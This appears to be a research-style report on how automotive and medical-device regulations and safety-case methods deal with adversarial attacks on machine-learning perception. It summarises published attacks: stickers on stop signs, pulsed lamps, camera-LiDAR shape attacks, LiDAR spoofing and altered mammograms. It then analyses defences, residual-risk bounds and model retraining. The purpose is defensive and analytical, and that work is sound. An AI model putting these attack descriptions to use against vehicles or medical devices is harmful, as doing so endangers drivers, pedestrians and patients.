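ISO/SAE 21434 also permits other methods. The simplest rates attacks only by how close the attacker has to be, so attacks over a network are rated most feasible and attacks that need physical access least. An attack using a lamp in front of the car would probably get a low rating, even after the attack was published. This method suits remote hacking, where one person can attack thousands of cars, better than it suits attacks on what a camera sees.

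AI agents that can reproduce published attacks should lower the scores for time and expertise, even for attacks published without code. Engineers can account for this when they rate a known attack. But an attack that nobody on the team has thought of gets no score, and the standard's method has no way to estimate how many such attacks there are.

### What the safety standards leave out

Carmakers follow separate safety standards, written mainly with accidents in mind. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is inadequate, such as when a camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. It excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

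ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and it calls for developers to search for unknown hazardous ones through road tests and simulation. Developers could well find that fence stripes confuse a stereo camera, because cars pass fences every day, but they would probably not find the pulsed lamp, which nobody encounters until an attacker builds one.

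ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this approach to AI in road vehicles. It addresses risks from an AI component's insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, and calls for developers to argue that the AI is safe enough. A sign reader that fails on a stickered sign has produced an insufficient output whatever the reason for the sticker, so its robustness is relevant to the standard. But the standard is about safety engineering and provides no method for rating attackers.

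UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a full safety case. It gives developers long lists of hazards to consider but sets no pass mark for vehicle performance. The safety case must address security where it affects safety, but other standards cover the technical work.

A carmaker that follows all of these standards could still overlook Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign. Its safety engineers might test ordinary graffiti and leave malicious patterns to the security team, while the security team might concentrate on the car's electronics and treat a damaged road sign as a safety matter. The standards don't prevent the two teams from working together, but someone has to notice that both are responsible for the problem.

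### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

A newer UN regulation may make this gap harder to defend. On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulation relies on a safety case and requires the manufacturer to have a safety management system. It will be Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles.

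After adoption, the UN notifies participating countries before the regulation takes effect, and it does not bind those that object. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts suppliers, expected implementation around late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026). The forum also adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries that write such rules into national law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith report in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that Canada is expected to update its standards in the coming years.

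Manufacturers will have to show that their driving systems do not pose an unreasonable risk, which is a broader requirement than dealing with cyber threats to electronic components. If a few stickers can make a driverless car run a stop sign, the car has a safety problem, and an assessor could ask about it without first deciding whether a sticker counts as a cyberattack. However, the regulation covers only automated driving, so an ordinary car whose speed assistance reads signs will still fall under R155.

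### What the FDA asks device makers to assume

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies can sell medical devices in the United States. Companies applying for permission can follow the FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), issued on 3 February 2026 to replace a June 2025 version. RAPS's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance* describes edits that align the guidance with the quality management rules, which had changed just before.

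The guidance is not binding, but since March 2023 a law behind it has required companies to submit cybersecurity information for any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A mammogram classifier that runs on a networked hospital computer would normally meet that description.

The FDA recommends that companies submit a threat model covering the device and everything connected to it, and that they state their assumptions about the place where the device will be used. For example, it recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay the data that passes through it.

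Mirsky and colleagues gained roughly this power by hiding a computer in a radiology department. The FDA's assumption covers far more changes to a scan than an ℓp ball does. The device has to check that the scan is authentic, so the company does not have to predict which change the attacker will make. Authenticity, which includes integrity, comes first on the FDA's list of security objectives.

The assumption does not cover a doctor who misleads the classifier while taking the picture, because that requires no access to the network. The company itself would have to add dishonest users to its threat model.

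The FDA also asks companies to describe how one attack could harm many patients. An attack on the archive that stores a hospital's scans could do this.

### Exploitability instead of probability

Device makers usually assess safety risks by estimating the likelihood and severity of harm. The FDA says that nobody can calculate the likelihood of an attack from historical data or modelling, so it asks for a separate security assessment based on exploitability, or how easily someone could take advantage of a weakness.

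There is no known real case of an attacker altering scans, so a company that relied on past incidents could estimate the probability as close to zero. An exploitability assessment instead requires the company to consider how easily an attacker could reach the scans.

The FDA also wants companies to reassess software faults that clinicians trigger only occasionally, since an attacker could trigger them continuously.

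Before a device goes on sale, its maker may either assume the worst about exploitability or justify a milder assumption that covers the device's whole life. The FDA warns that exploitability is likely to rise over that time, and that an attacker will probably find it easier to repeat what a hired tester has already done. The pulsed lamp's changing score is an example of this process. For the assessment, the FDA refers companies to its *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016).

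### Altered inputs in AI devices

The cybersecurity guidance applies to devices with and without AI. In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. In the validation section, the FDA asks companies to assess, where the risk justifies it, how robust the model is to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data". That wording suits changes such as a new scanner or an unusual group of patients. Applying it to attacks raises the question of which ones a company could reasonably have foreseen, and that set grows as researchers publish new attacks.

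The draft's cybersecurity section is more direct about attacks. Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations* says the section tells companies to address threats including data poisoning, model theft and model evasion, the security term for fooling a model with adversarial examples. The list also includes overfitting, bias and performance drift, which can all occur without an attacker.

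The draft was still not final on 2 October 2026, when Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for the following twelve months. Lawyers at Hogan Lovells, in *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, say FDA reviewers are already asking dramatically more questions about AI security, even for products that do not connect to the internet. The lawyers advise device companies and see only their own clients' cases, but they would be among the first to notice such a change.

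### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. The Act explicitly lists poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, among these attacks.

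The reference to unauthorised third parties clearly covers a hacker who alters a mammogram, but it may not cover insiders. A doctor who alters a patient's photograph to justify a bill, for example, is an authorised user. The later words about inputs designed to cause mistakes are not limited to unauthorised third parties, so they may still cover the doctor.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify which input perturbations a high-risk system must withstand or how accurate it must remain under attack. Article 13 requires the system's instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that its developer tested. A hospital could cite this requirement when asking which attacks the tests covered.

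None of these duties applies to a mammogram classifier yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. It moved the start date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of the Act's first annex, which include medical-device law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must comply from 2 December 2027.

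Cars are in Section B, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Carmakers therefore have no 2028 deadline for making their sign readers resist adversarial examples, and R155 still applies.

Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules partly because companies lacked the technical standards needed to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. Once the EU has recognised a standard, developers who follow it can presume they meet the matching part of the law. Whoever writes the standard on AI cybersecurity will therefore in effect decide how much testing counts as "appropriate", and may have to choose which attacks to test against.

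In the US standards agency NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues single out three kinds of defence against evasion: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a network's behaviour. The first two reduce accuracy, and the third needs so much computation that it is hard to use on large models. No vision system could meet a European standard that demanded resilience to every adversarial example.

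### Who writes the threat model, and who checks it

| | Cars under R155 | Devices under the FDA's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who states the threat model? | The manufacturer, starting from the UN's list of threats | The manufacturer, using a method it chooses and justifies |
| Who checks it? | An approval authority or its technical service, from documents and sample tests | FDA reviewers, from the documents and test results in the application |
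| When does it change? | The manufacturer keeps it current, reports at least yearly and renews its certificate at least every three years | The manufacturer updates it when new threats, weaknesses or harms come to light |

In both industries, the company that wants to sell the product also describes the attacker. It knows the system best, but it has a reason to describe an attacker that its product can withstand. The checks are better at catching a poor defence against a listed attack than an attack missing from the list, although both regulators can refuse an application with too little information.

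R155 sets a firmer timetable than the FDA does. Carmakers must report every year on new attacks and confirm that existing defences still work, so they cannot easily ignore a paper about lamps and cameras for long. The FDA's recommendation to update depends more on the company noticing that something has changed.

The FDA has the better starting assumption. R155's annex mostly lists methods of attack, and such a list goes out of date. The FDA's assumption of a hostile network describes what the attacker can reach, so it remains useful when somebody invents a new way to alter a scan. The equivalent for a car would be to assume that anyone can put any object, picture or light in front of its cameras. R155 does not require carmakers to assume this, and it would be much harder to design for. A hospital can have its scanner sign each image cryptographically, but a stop sign carries no signature,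 so the car would have to check its camera images against a map or another sensor.

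## How does a safety case depend on its assumptions about the attacker?

A carmaker can argue that its car is safe because the sign reader resists attacks, or because the car stays safe even when the sign reader is wrong. The first argument requires a description of the attacker, while the second requires a much less detailed one but depends on other assumptions.

### A safety argument for the sign reader

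Suppose a company wants to show that nobody can make its driverless car dangerous by tampering with road signs. It supports this top claim with three smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | If attackers use stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim: tampering with signs does not make the car drive dangerously | The three claims below | Unsupported |
| Ordinary signs: the reader identifies untouched signs | Road tests | Still supported |
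| Tampered signs: the reader identifies signs that someone has altered | 99 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255 | Unsupported |
| Driving: the car obeys every sign that it reads correctly | Simulation and track tests | Still supported |

The 99 percent figure is generous, since the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model described earlier reached only 51 percent. But even at 99 percent, if attackers use stickers, no evidence supports the claim about tampered signs. The top claim is then unsupported too, because it depends on all three subclaims.

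The claim about tampered signs might still be true, because most of the sticker patterns that researchers tried on four production cars failed. But the company would have to cite that evidence instead of its own test, and would then be assuming that attackers use similar patterns.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) calls a condition like the 8/255 limit a sideclaim. It lists sideclaims separately because they are often the main source of remaining doubt.

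A reviewer would look for defeaters. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence for it. An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, so the claim could be false even if the evidence is sound.

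In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) sort defeaters by cause instead. They grouped examples from six safety arguments in ten papers into seven categories, four of which apply to the sign reader's argument. Each defeater in the table completes the sentence "The car is safe, unless…"

| Defeater | Type | Category |
|---|---|---|
| a stickered stop sign fools this reader, as one fooled a research model | Rebutting | Adversarial |
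| a stronger search would find errors that the robustness test missed | Undermining | Evidence validity |
| attackers use stickers or light instead of small pixel changes | Undercutting | Adversarial |
| attackers put up false signs, which none of the three smaller claims covers | Undercutting | Requirements |
| someone invents an attack that nobody has thought of | Undercutting | Uncertainty |

The company can work on most of these by running a stronger search, testing stickers on its own cars and adding a claim about false signs, but it cannot test an attack that nobody has thought of. Gohar and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" in their taxonomy, but they warn that a fixed set of categories may make analysts less inventive about new problems.

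The company might also dismiss a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reason for each dismissal and the assumption it relies on. If the company dismissed sticker attacks because they rarely fool production cars, a reviewer could reopen the question when somebody designs a more effective sticker.

### A limit on the attacker's success rate

Let p be the probability that an attack inside the assumed set succeeds, and let u be the probability that an attempted attack lies outside it. Then

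P(success) = (1 − u) × p + u × (success rate outside the set)

The company knows nothing about the success rate outside the set, so it has to allow for the worst value, which is 1:

P(success) ≤ (1 − u) × p + u

If p is 0.01 and u is 0.1, the limit is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109. The table shows how it changes.

| p | u | Limit on P(success) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.109 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |
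| 0 | 0.1 | 0.100 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.060 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Making the model ten times better against the expected attacks lowers the limit by less than one percentage point. Halving u nearly halves it.

Adversarial training can still be worthwhile because it reduces p. Reducing p to zero would lower the limit by (1 − u) × p, and reducing u to zero would lower it by u × (1 − p), so eliminating p helps more whenever p is larger than u. For the CIFAR-10 model with 51 percent robust accuracy, p is 0.49 and the limit is 0.541, most of which comes from attacks inside the assumed set.

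Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general formula for the risk of relying on an argument that may be wrong:

R = P_ok × R_ok + (1 − P_ok) × R_not-ok

P_ok is the probability that the argument is correct, R_ok is the risk if it is, and R_not-ok is the risk if it isn't. Setting P_ok to 1 − u, R_ok to p and R_not-ok to 1 gives the limit above.

Their rule for sideclaims gives the same figure. An assessor multiplies confidence in a claim's support by confidence in the sideclaim, so 99 percent for the robustness test and 90 percent for the assumption about attackers give 89.1 percent confidence in the claim, or 10.9 percent doubt. But the two calculations describe different situations. The first applies when one attack in ten falls outside the set, and the second when the assessor is 90 percent sure that no attack ever will. If the assessor is wrong, every attack might fall outside the set.

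The defence can also change u. Suppose the company improves its reader and cuts p from 0.2 to 0.01. Attackers notice that small pixel changes no longer work and try other attacks, so u rises from 0.1 to 0.5. The limit then rises from 0.28 to 0.505. The real success rate may not have risen, because some of the new attacks will fail, but the company can guarantee less than before.

### Keeping the car safe when the reader is wrong

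The company could instead claim that no wrong answer from the sign reader, on its own, makes the car drive dangerously. To support this claim, the car compares each reading with a map. If the map shows a stop sign, the car stops even when the sign reader reports a speed limit. Separate software caps the car's speed for each type of road, whatever limit the sign reader reports. Radar and LiDAR check for crossing traffic before the car enters a junction. If the car cannot resolve a disagreement between these sources, it slows down and stops somewhere safe.

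Engineers can test this design without knowing how an attacker would fool the sign reader. They can't try every possible picture of a stop sign, but a reader that recognizes 100 signs can make only 100 mistakes about each one, because it can either give one of 99 wrong answers or miss the sign. Engineers can feed all 10,000 errors into a simulator and watch what the car does. False signs on an empty road add another 100. If the reader's answer changes from moment to moment, the list gets much longer, and the engineers would still have to choose which sequences to test.

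Some errors also matter more than others. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than misreading it as 70 mph. They add that backup from components that do not use machine learning may reduce what developers must prove about the model.

If h is the probability that a successful attack gets past all these checks and creates danger, then

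P(danger) ≤ [ (1 − u) × p + u ] × h

When h is 0.05, the limit falls from 0.109 to 0.0055, or about one attempted attack in 180. The checks reduce the danger from attacks both inside and outside the assumed set, which further training cannot be relied on to do.

Every rule for settling disagreements between the sign reader and the map gives the wrong result in some situation. If the car always obeys the lower of two speed limits, an attacker with a false 5 km/h sign can make it crawl along a motorway. If it ignores signs that contradict the map, it will speed through roadworks with a temporary limit. A stop sign put up last week may not be on the map, so the car would depend on the sign reader and on its check for crossing traffic. Attackers can also exploit the safe stop, as the protesters with traffic cones did.

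The new argument still relies on the assumption that an attack on the sign reader will not also defeat the checks. This assumption is easier to examine than a limit on pixel values, because engineers can list what each check depends on and ask who could reach it.

### When one attack defeats several checks

*Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance for the car industry by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, explains that the benefit of a backup depends on how closely its failures are correlated with those of the main system. It cites the 2003 North American blackout, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

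Let β be the share of successful attacks that also disable the checks, and let h₀ be the probability that the checks fail in the remaining cases. Then

h = β + (1 − β) × h₀

If a single check fails 5 percent of the time (h₀ = 0.05), two independent checks of that quality would both fail 0.25 percent of the time. The table gives the resulting limit on P(danger), starting from the 0.109 above.

| | No common cause (β = 0) | Some common cause (β = 0.1) |
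|---|---|---|
| One check | 0.0055 | 0.0158 |
| Two checks | 0.0003 | 0.0111 |

The second check cuts the danger by a factor of 20 if the reader and its checks have no common cause of failure, but by only about 30 percent if one successful attack in ten disables all of them. The company would do better to find out what the reader and its checks have in common.

Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the same problem with ordinary software. If testing gives 95 percent confidence and an independent code analysis gives 90 percent, the two together give 99.5 percent, because the doubts of 5 and 10 percent multiply to 0.5 percent. But if assessors are only 90 percent confident that the methods are independent and adequate, overall confidence drops to 89.5 percent, below the 95 percent from testing alone.

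The sign reader and the map could easily share a weakness. If the map company updates its maps with pictures from cars that use the same reader, a stop sign altered with stickers could disappear from the map as well. Adding radar and LiDAR helps the car detect crossing traffic, but the car usually interprets their data with machine learning too. Only the speed cap works without a view of the road, as long as the car knows which road it is on.

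Several teams have designed attacks on cars that combine a camera with LiDAR. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) changed the shape of ordinary-looking objects such as traffic cones. Shape affects both how an object looks in a picture and how it reflects laser light, so one change can hide the object from both sensors. The objects escaped detection more than 90 percent of the time, and in simulation a car running an industry-grade driving system hit them in every run. The team also 3D-printed an object and found that the attack still worked on data recorded by real sensors.

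Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked only the LiDAR. They added false laser points along the camera's line of sight to a real vehicle, which made the vehicle seem nearer or farther than it was. The camera detected a vehicle in that direction but could not measure its distance accurately enough to expose the error. The attack succeeded 70 to 90 percent of the time against the most vulnerable systems.

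These results concern obstacles rather than signs, but they still matter for β. *What Would Trojans Do?* found that combining sensors helps against an attacker who considers only the camera. A company that estimates β from camera-only attacks will underestimate it for an attacker who has studied the whole car.

### The radiologist as a second check

A hospital can similarly argue that a wrong score from its mammogram classifier does not by itself cause a missed cancer, because a radiologist reads every scan before seeing the score. Suppose radiologists miss 20 percent of cancers when they read alone, and an attack on the classifier succeeds at most 10.9 percent of the time. If the two errors are independent, the radiologist and the classifier both miss at most 0.109 × 0.2, or 2.2 percent, of the cancers in attacked scans.

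The errors are unlikely to be independent if the radiologist sees the score first. In the study that Hall described, sensitivity was 32 percent higher without the AI's mistaken suggestions. That gap would cut the radiologist's sensitivity in this example from 80 to about 61 percent, and the share of cancers that both the AI and the radiologist miss would rise to 4.3 percent.

Experience offers only limited protection against wrong suggestions from a machine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82 percent of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 percent for the least experienced. The study did not measure how many cancers the radiologists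 missed, but it shows that a wrong suggestion can strongly affect even an expert's judgement.

Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to account for this tendency, known as automation bias, when they rely on human oversight. For a cancer-screening system, they also want the safety case to record how far an independent clinician scrutinises the output.

If the radiologist reads the scan first, the classifier's score can't influence the reading. But a human reader adds almost no protection if the attacker has changed the tissue in the stored scan, as Mirsky and colleagues did, because the radiologist and the classifier then receive the same false image. The hospital needs a different check against that attack, such as a digital fingerprint from the scanner or a second examination of the patient.

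### What assurance methods do with the assumption

AMLAS is a step-by-step method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. It requires developers to write down their assumptions, check that they hold while the system is in use, and plan what to do when one fails. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that works only in daylight. The car measures the light level and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark.

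An assumption about attackers is much harder to monitor than one about lighting, which a light sensor can check. The car can't measure whether an attacker altered a sign within a perturbation limit of 8/255, because it has only the altered image and no original to compare it with. Detectors of adversarial examples are meant to recognize altered images without the original, but adaptive attacks have broken many of them.

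AMLAS also tells developers to consider faulty inputs, including those that adversaries cause, and to design the whole system to stay acceptably safe when the model gives wrong answers that the developers have predicted. The second requirement is more useful when the attacker is unknown, because engineers can list the wrong answers a sign reader could give.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), sets a stricter standard. The justification for a safety claim should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. The original argument for the sign reader doesn't meet this standard, because one credible paper on sticker attacks would change its conclusion. The argument based on maps and speed caps comes closer, because a new way of fooling the sign reader would not affect it unless the same attack also defeated those checks.

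Bloomfield and Rushby (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024) examine an argument's logic, its probability of being right, how it responds to deliberate challenges, and its residual risks. They calculate probabilities only after the logic has been checked and the team has dealt with the defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. A company therefore cannot use good road-test results to make up for an assumption that nobody believes.

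The method lets a team leave a doubt unresolved if it can show that the likelihood of being wrong about it, combined with the worst possible consequence, stays below a threshold. Small doubts can add up, so ten minor warnings from a code checker might be acceptable, but not a hundred. An unknown attack on a sign reader is not a small doubt, because nobody can state its likelihood and the worst consequence is a fatal crash. The team would have to limit the harm instead.

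Published safety cases offer few examples to follow. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The case follows every stage of AMLAS and documents its evidence in detail, but it leaves out security because ISO 21448, the safety standard the team was working towards, excludes hostile attacks. SMIRK rejects inputs that look unlike its training data, which might catch some attacks, but nobody has argued that it would.

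*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) calculates how far to trust a self-parking car's obstacle detector while the car is moving, using conditions such as rain, fog, light and speed. Its list of conditions that could cause a missed obstacle does not include tampering, so on a clear, bright day the calculated trust might be high even when the car is facing an adversarial pattern.

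Gohar and colleagues found defeaters that involve deliberate attacks, but their example is someone jamming a drone's radio link, and they refer readers elsewhere for attacks on computer vision. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest a broader reason why there are few examples to follow. Traditional safety cases rely on stable designs and known ways of failing, whereas developers often discover how an AI system can fail only after they have built it.

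### Does a probability of attack mean anything?

The value of 0.1 for u was invented, and a real company would have no good way to measure it. The FDA tells device makers that they cannot get the likelihood of an attack from historical data. Engineers disagree about whether assessors should put numbers on such quantities.

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument and constructed cases in which the methods gave absurd results. Bloomfield and Rushby recount one case that bears on unknown attacks, in which a system is argued to be safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 85 percent to 0.01 percent, the method lowered confidence in safety only from 89.5 to 86.4 percent. A company using this method could leave most attacks off its list and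 hardly affect its score. *Defeater Cards* also warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the fault lies in the method. Their own method multiplies by confidence in the list, so the same change lowers confidence in safety from 76.5 to 0.009 percent, and their logical check would have rejected the argument before anyone did the calculation. They add that words can mislead as badly as numbers. People understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, which contributed to its failure. But they acknowledge that managers of the space shuttle Challenger relied on numerical risk estimates that did not reflect engineers' serious concerns. They regard a confidence figure as a considered opinion, useful mainly for comparing options and finding weak points.

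Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried an earlier version of the method on part of an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out cyberattacks. That part had only seven components, but 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each. The team found such figures very hard to justify, though producing them improved the argument. By the same arithmetic, a carmaker that is 90 percent confident in its assumption about attackers could not reach 95 percent overall, even if it were certain of everything else.

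Many teams don't put a number on their confidence in a safety case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a common approach in which engineers address defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) until they no longer consider them a significant source of doubt, then describe their confidence as "adequate". This avoids false precision, but a reviewer can't tell how much that confidence depends on assumptions about the attacker.

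A rough estimate of u is enough for some decisions. When p is 0.01, attacks outside the assumed set account for most of the limit whether u is 0.02, 0.1 or 0.3, so the company should work on containing the harm before improving the reader further. But to defend a public claim that at most 2 percent of attacks will succeed, without relying on other checks, the company would have to show that no more than about 1 percent of attacks fall outside its assumptions, and it has no data to estimate that.

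## What should happen when a new attack appears after deployment?

A company may find out that an attack lies outside its assumptions only after selling the product. It can then update the model, restrict what the model controls, or switch the model off.

### A looser limit while the attack is new

The usual robustness test ends in failure once an attack succeeds too often, but a company has to keep running its product afterwards. In *Position*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) therefore argue that researchers should also judge a defence by how quickly it recovers. They proposed a goal called continual adaptive robustness, which Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues later stated in a simpler form.

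Let K(t) be the set of attacks that the defender knows at time t, and let L(t) be the model's average loss when each image faces the most damaging attack in K(t). The goal sets two limits on this loss, with a grace period Δt between them:

L(t) ≤ δ_unknown, if the defender learned of an attack less than Δt ago

L(t) ≤ δ_known, at all other times

Suppose a carmaker allows its sign reader an error rate of up to 50 percent under known attacks, and up to 80 percent under a new attack during a 30-day grace period. If somebody publishes a new light attack on 1 March, the 80 percent limit applies until 31 March. A sign reader that fails on every sign under the new attack exceeds even that limit, so the carmaker needs some robustness to attacks it has never seen as well as a quick way to update.

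Response time is measured from when the defender learns of the attack. If criminals used the light for a year before anyone noticed, the sign reader could still satisfy this definition throughout that year. The 2024 version was stricter because its looser limit also covered attacks known only to the attacker, but a company could not check whether it met that requirement.

### Updating a model one attack at a time

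Continual robust training, a method developed by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, starts with 100 rounds of adversarial training against the first known attack. Each time a new attack appears, developers fine-tune the model by training it for ten more rounds. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks first, followed by spatial warping, ℓ∞ attacks and colour changes.

Fine-tuning on only the newest attack made the model less robust to earlier ones. Training on warping raised accuracy under warping from 2.08 to 54.5 percent but cut accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.7 to 45.45 percent. The next update, for ℓ∞ attacks, cut accuracy under warping to 11.17 percent. After all three updates, union accuracy over the four attacks was 2.49 percent, barely above the 1.24 percent before the first update.

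Developers can reduce forgetting by continuing to train on old attacks, which researchers call replay. One version, based on a 2022 method by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, uses a single attack for each batch of images and picks it with probability

recent loss under this attack / sum of recent losses under all known attacks

If the recent losses are 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks and 1.5 for warping, for example, the program picks warping for three batches in four.

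Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues combined this with adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, which penalises how far an attack can move the model's class scores. The table shows the combined method's accuracy in percent after each stage.

| Latest attack added | No attack | ℓ2 | Warping | ℓ∞ | Colour | Union of four | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 89.43 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 31.27 | 17.17 |
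| Warping | 86.03 | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 15.29 | 3.47 |
| ℓ∞ | 86.57 | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.52 | 2.87 |
| Colour | 87.62 | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 3.35 |

The whole sequence took 26.86 hours and ended at 34.92 percent union accuracy. Training from scratch on all four attacks with the worst-case objective took 61.09 hours and reached 37.44 percent. The company would also have to repeat that training if a fifth attack appeared, whereas each update took about three hours.

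The second row shows why patching a model this way is risky. Updating the model to resist warping more than halved its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, which the developers had not yet encountered. An attacker who already knew about ℓ∞ attacks would have found the patched model easier to fool than the original.

The penalty's benefit was clearest before the first update. The three updates together raised union accuracy by less than four percentage points, so most of the final robustness came from the regularised initial training. Replay without the penalty ended with slightly higher union accuracy, reaching 36.02 percent in 26.75 hours when each update used the worst-case objective, but its accuracy on unaltered images was four points lower.

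The penalty helped much less on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and generally didn't help on CIFAR-100. Training from scratch beat fine-tuning on both datasets. Random-noise penalties had improved robustness to unforeseen attacks when used in initial training, but they often lowered union accuracy when used in fine-tuning. The researchers do not know whether developers should generally update a model or retrain it from scratch, or how to choose the first attack.

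Union accuracy also assumes one attack per image. Dai, Xiang and colleagues note that an attacker can apply several in sequence, such as by warping an image and then changing its colours. A model that resists each change separately may still fail when the two are combined.

### Noticing an attack and reproducing it

Continual robust training needs a program that can apply the new attack to thousands of training images. Developers can write one if researchers have published the attack or the company's own security team found it. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues say that if an attacker found it and kept it secret, the company would need a monitoring system that could detect the attack and recreate it.

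Dai, Xiang and colleagues call the harder version of the problem adversarial resilience, where developers have only the altered images that reached the model, without the originals or the correct answers. Attackers who know that the developers train on such images can submit some that damage the next version. Current training methods also need many examples. The researchers suggest having a detector pick out suspicious images for a person to label, or using an image generator to estimate the originals, though attackers could target either system.

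Reproducing a published attack can also be difficult. To train against pulsed light, a carmaker would first have to work out how the pulses affect its own camera's exposures. Retraining would not help against a realistic artificial tumour added to a scan, because the altered scan really does show a tumour.

A carmaker could look for attacks by recording every disagreement between its sign readers and the map. A single disagreement may only mean that the map is out of date. If hundreds of cars misread the same sign, the company can send someone to inspect it, but that person won't find a projected pattern if the attacker has switched it off.

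A hospital could compare the classifier's scores with later diagnoses, but a missed cancer may not be discovered until the patient's next screening. The FDA warns in its postmarket guidance that devices may be unable to detect attacks themselves and may rely on network monitoring. It recommends designing devices to preserve evidence for investigators. UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to monitor for attacks and be able to analyse them afterwards.

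### How manufacturers respond to reports

Researchers who find a weakness often tell the manufacturer privately and allow time for a fix before they publish, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires makers of connected medical devices to have procedures for coordinated disclosure. The FDA also encourages companies to join an organisation that shares information about weaknesses across the industry. Sharing is especially useful for attacks on vision models, because an image that fools one company's model may fool another's.

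If a patient may have died or suffered serious injury because of a device, the manufacturer has to report it to the FDA. In one of the FDA's examples, a hospital reports harm from a malfunctioning device, and the manufacturer discovers the attack only when it investigates. An altered mammogram might never prompt such an investigation.

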